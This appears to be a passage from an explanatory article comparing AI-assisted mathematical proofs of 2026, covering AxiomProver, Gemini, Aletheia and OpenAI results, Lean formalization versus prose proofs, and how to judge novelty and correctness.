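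Other DeepMind projects were collaborations. Quanta Magazine describes one in which Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two other mathematicians worked with two DeepMind researchers on ways of placing spheres inside certain geometric spaces. AI tools based on Gemini proved a simple case. The mathematicians saw from that proof how to handle the general case, sketched an argument, and had the AI fill in the details. Vakil couldn't say whether the central idea came from the people or the model. The Chen–Gendron project involved a similar exchange, but the AI's suggestion came first.

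Another system, AlphaEvolve, writes and improves computer programs instead of proofs. Five mathematicians used it to look for large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck. When they studied the program it produced, they noticed high-dimensional cubes in a structure that mathematicians had known about for 50 years. This kind of surprise was unlikely in AxiomProver's February tasks, because each one specified what to prove or calculate.

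Gemini also helped experts with 18 problems, mainly in computer science. For example, it found a three-item counterexample to a 2015 paper's conjecture that copying an item arriving in a data stream is always worth less than moving the original. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) explains that the model explores several lines of argument in parallel and that experts helped verify its answers.

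### The results side by side

| Result | Who asked, and when | Earlier attempts | Human help during the run | Check | Earlier solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Chen and Gendron, 2021 | By both of them | People chose the identity to prove in Lean | Lean for the identity, people for the rest | None found |
| Fel's conjecture | Fel, 2020 | By Fel | None reported | Lean | None found |
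| Partially regular primes | Axiom, 2026 | None known | None reported | Lean for the main theorem | None found |
| Dead ends | Axiom, 2026, after a 2024 paper | None known | None reported | Lean | Mirsky, 1947 |
| Erdős 728 | Erdős and colleagues, 1975 | Related work only | A follow-up request | Lean | None found, but a similar method from 2015 |
| Erdős 1051 | Erdős and Graham, 1980 | Related work only | None | Experts, later Lean | None found |
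| First Proof, OpenAI | The organizers | Solved by the organizers | Suggestions and requests for detail | Experts | Unpublished |
| First Proof, Aletheia | The organizers | Solved by the organizers | None | Experts | Unpublished |

The two Erdős problems had been open for about half a century, while Axiom's were at most six years old. But a problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily. The same may be true of Fel's conjecture.

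Records of serious attempts are more useful. Of Axiom's four results, the Chen–Gendron conjecture has the best record. Question 7 of First Proof has an even better one, because a specialist had published it as an open problem. Most of the other First Proof questions were lemmas from larger projects, and Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that many of them wouldn't be publishable alone.

Axiom overlooked an earlier solution, and First Proof had a related problem even though its authors had chosen the questions carefully. For question 10, a public model found a faster method than the one Tamara Kolda had written, and Kolda then traced the method's main idea to a 2016 paper that the model hadn't cited. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model may reproduce something from its training data without anyone knowing where it came from. The published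 files don't show whether this happened with AxiomProver's proof about dead ends.

### Proofs in ordinary language and proofs in Lean

A system that writes ordinary mathematics can cite any published theorem. Aletheia, for example, can search the web for a result in symplectic geometry and cite it. A complete Lean proof can't rely on a citation, and First Proof covered a range of fields that would have been hard to attempt in Lean in February.

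The drawback is that people have to check the answers. More than two thirds of the 200 Erdős answers that people graded were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia's own verifier had passed them. OpenAI first thought its answer to question 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official comments. The seven experts DeepMind asked about question 8 broadly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the proof left out too much detail to count as correct.

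Lean settles that kind of disagreement, because its kernel doesn't accept a proof with missing steps. Filling in those steps can also improve a proof. In March, a group working on an Erdős problem about matching whole numbers to distinct multiples noticed that a function in ChatGPT's draft could send two different inputs to the same output, which broke the argument. This puzzled them, because Aristotle had already produced a complete Lean proof. According to *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

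But formalization still took a lot of work. The Lean version of the paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051 has 8,513 lines. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which introduces the system that wrote this version, reports that Aristotle had failed on the same paper after tens of hours. The Chen–Gendron identity was far smaller and more convenient to formalize.

Neither approach shows that a result is new or that it answers the intended question. A complete Lean proof would close only part of the gap DeepMind found between its 200 candidate answers and the 13 meaningful ones, although *LeanMarathon* suggests that it closes all of it. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it could have accepted all of the other 50 failures, which were valid proofs of the wrong statement.

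*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging these projects by their full records, including the computing used, the human interventions and the search for earlier work. By that standard, the weak point of Axiom's results is that Axiom disclosed less about its runs than DeepMind did about its own.

The work on problem 728 combined the two approaches. GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument in prose, and Aristotle turned it into Lean. AxiomProver did both jobs itself, which is convenient but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the idea came before the Lean proof or emerged while the system was writing it.

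### The rest of 2026

Later AI proofs soon made February's results look modest. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof, and that many consider it worthy of a top journal. In June, First Proof tested four selected systems on a second batch of questions, with formal grading (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines, and critics disputed the credit and whether the formal statement matched the intended problem.

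On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The same day, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Unlike Fel's conjecture, these were among the most famous problems in mathematics, and many experts had tried to solve them. Ordinary-language proofs also arrived in much larger numbers. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half of the manuscripts were still unverified, and Liu reports that OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen within days. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August for their interest and difficulty, and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 percent of them with $300 of computing per problem.
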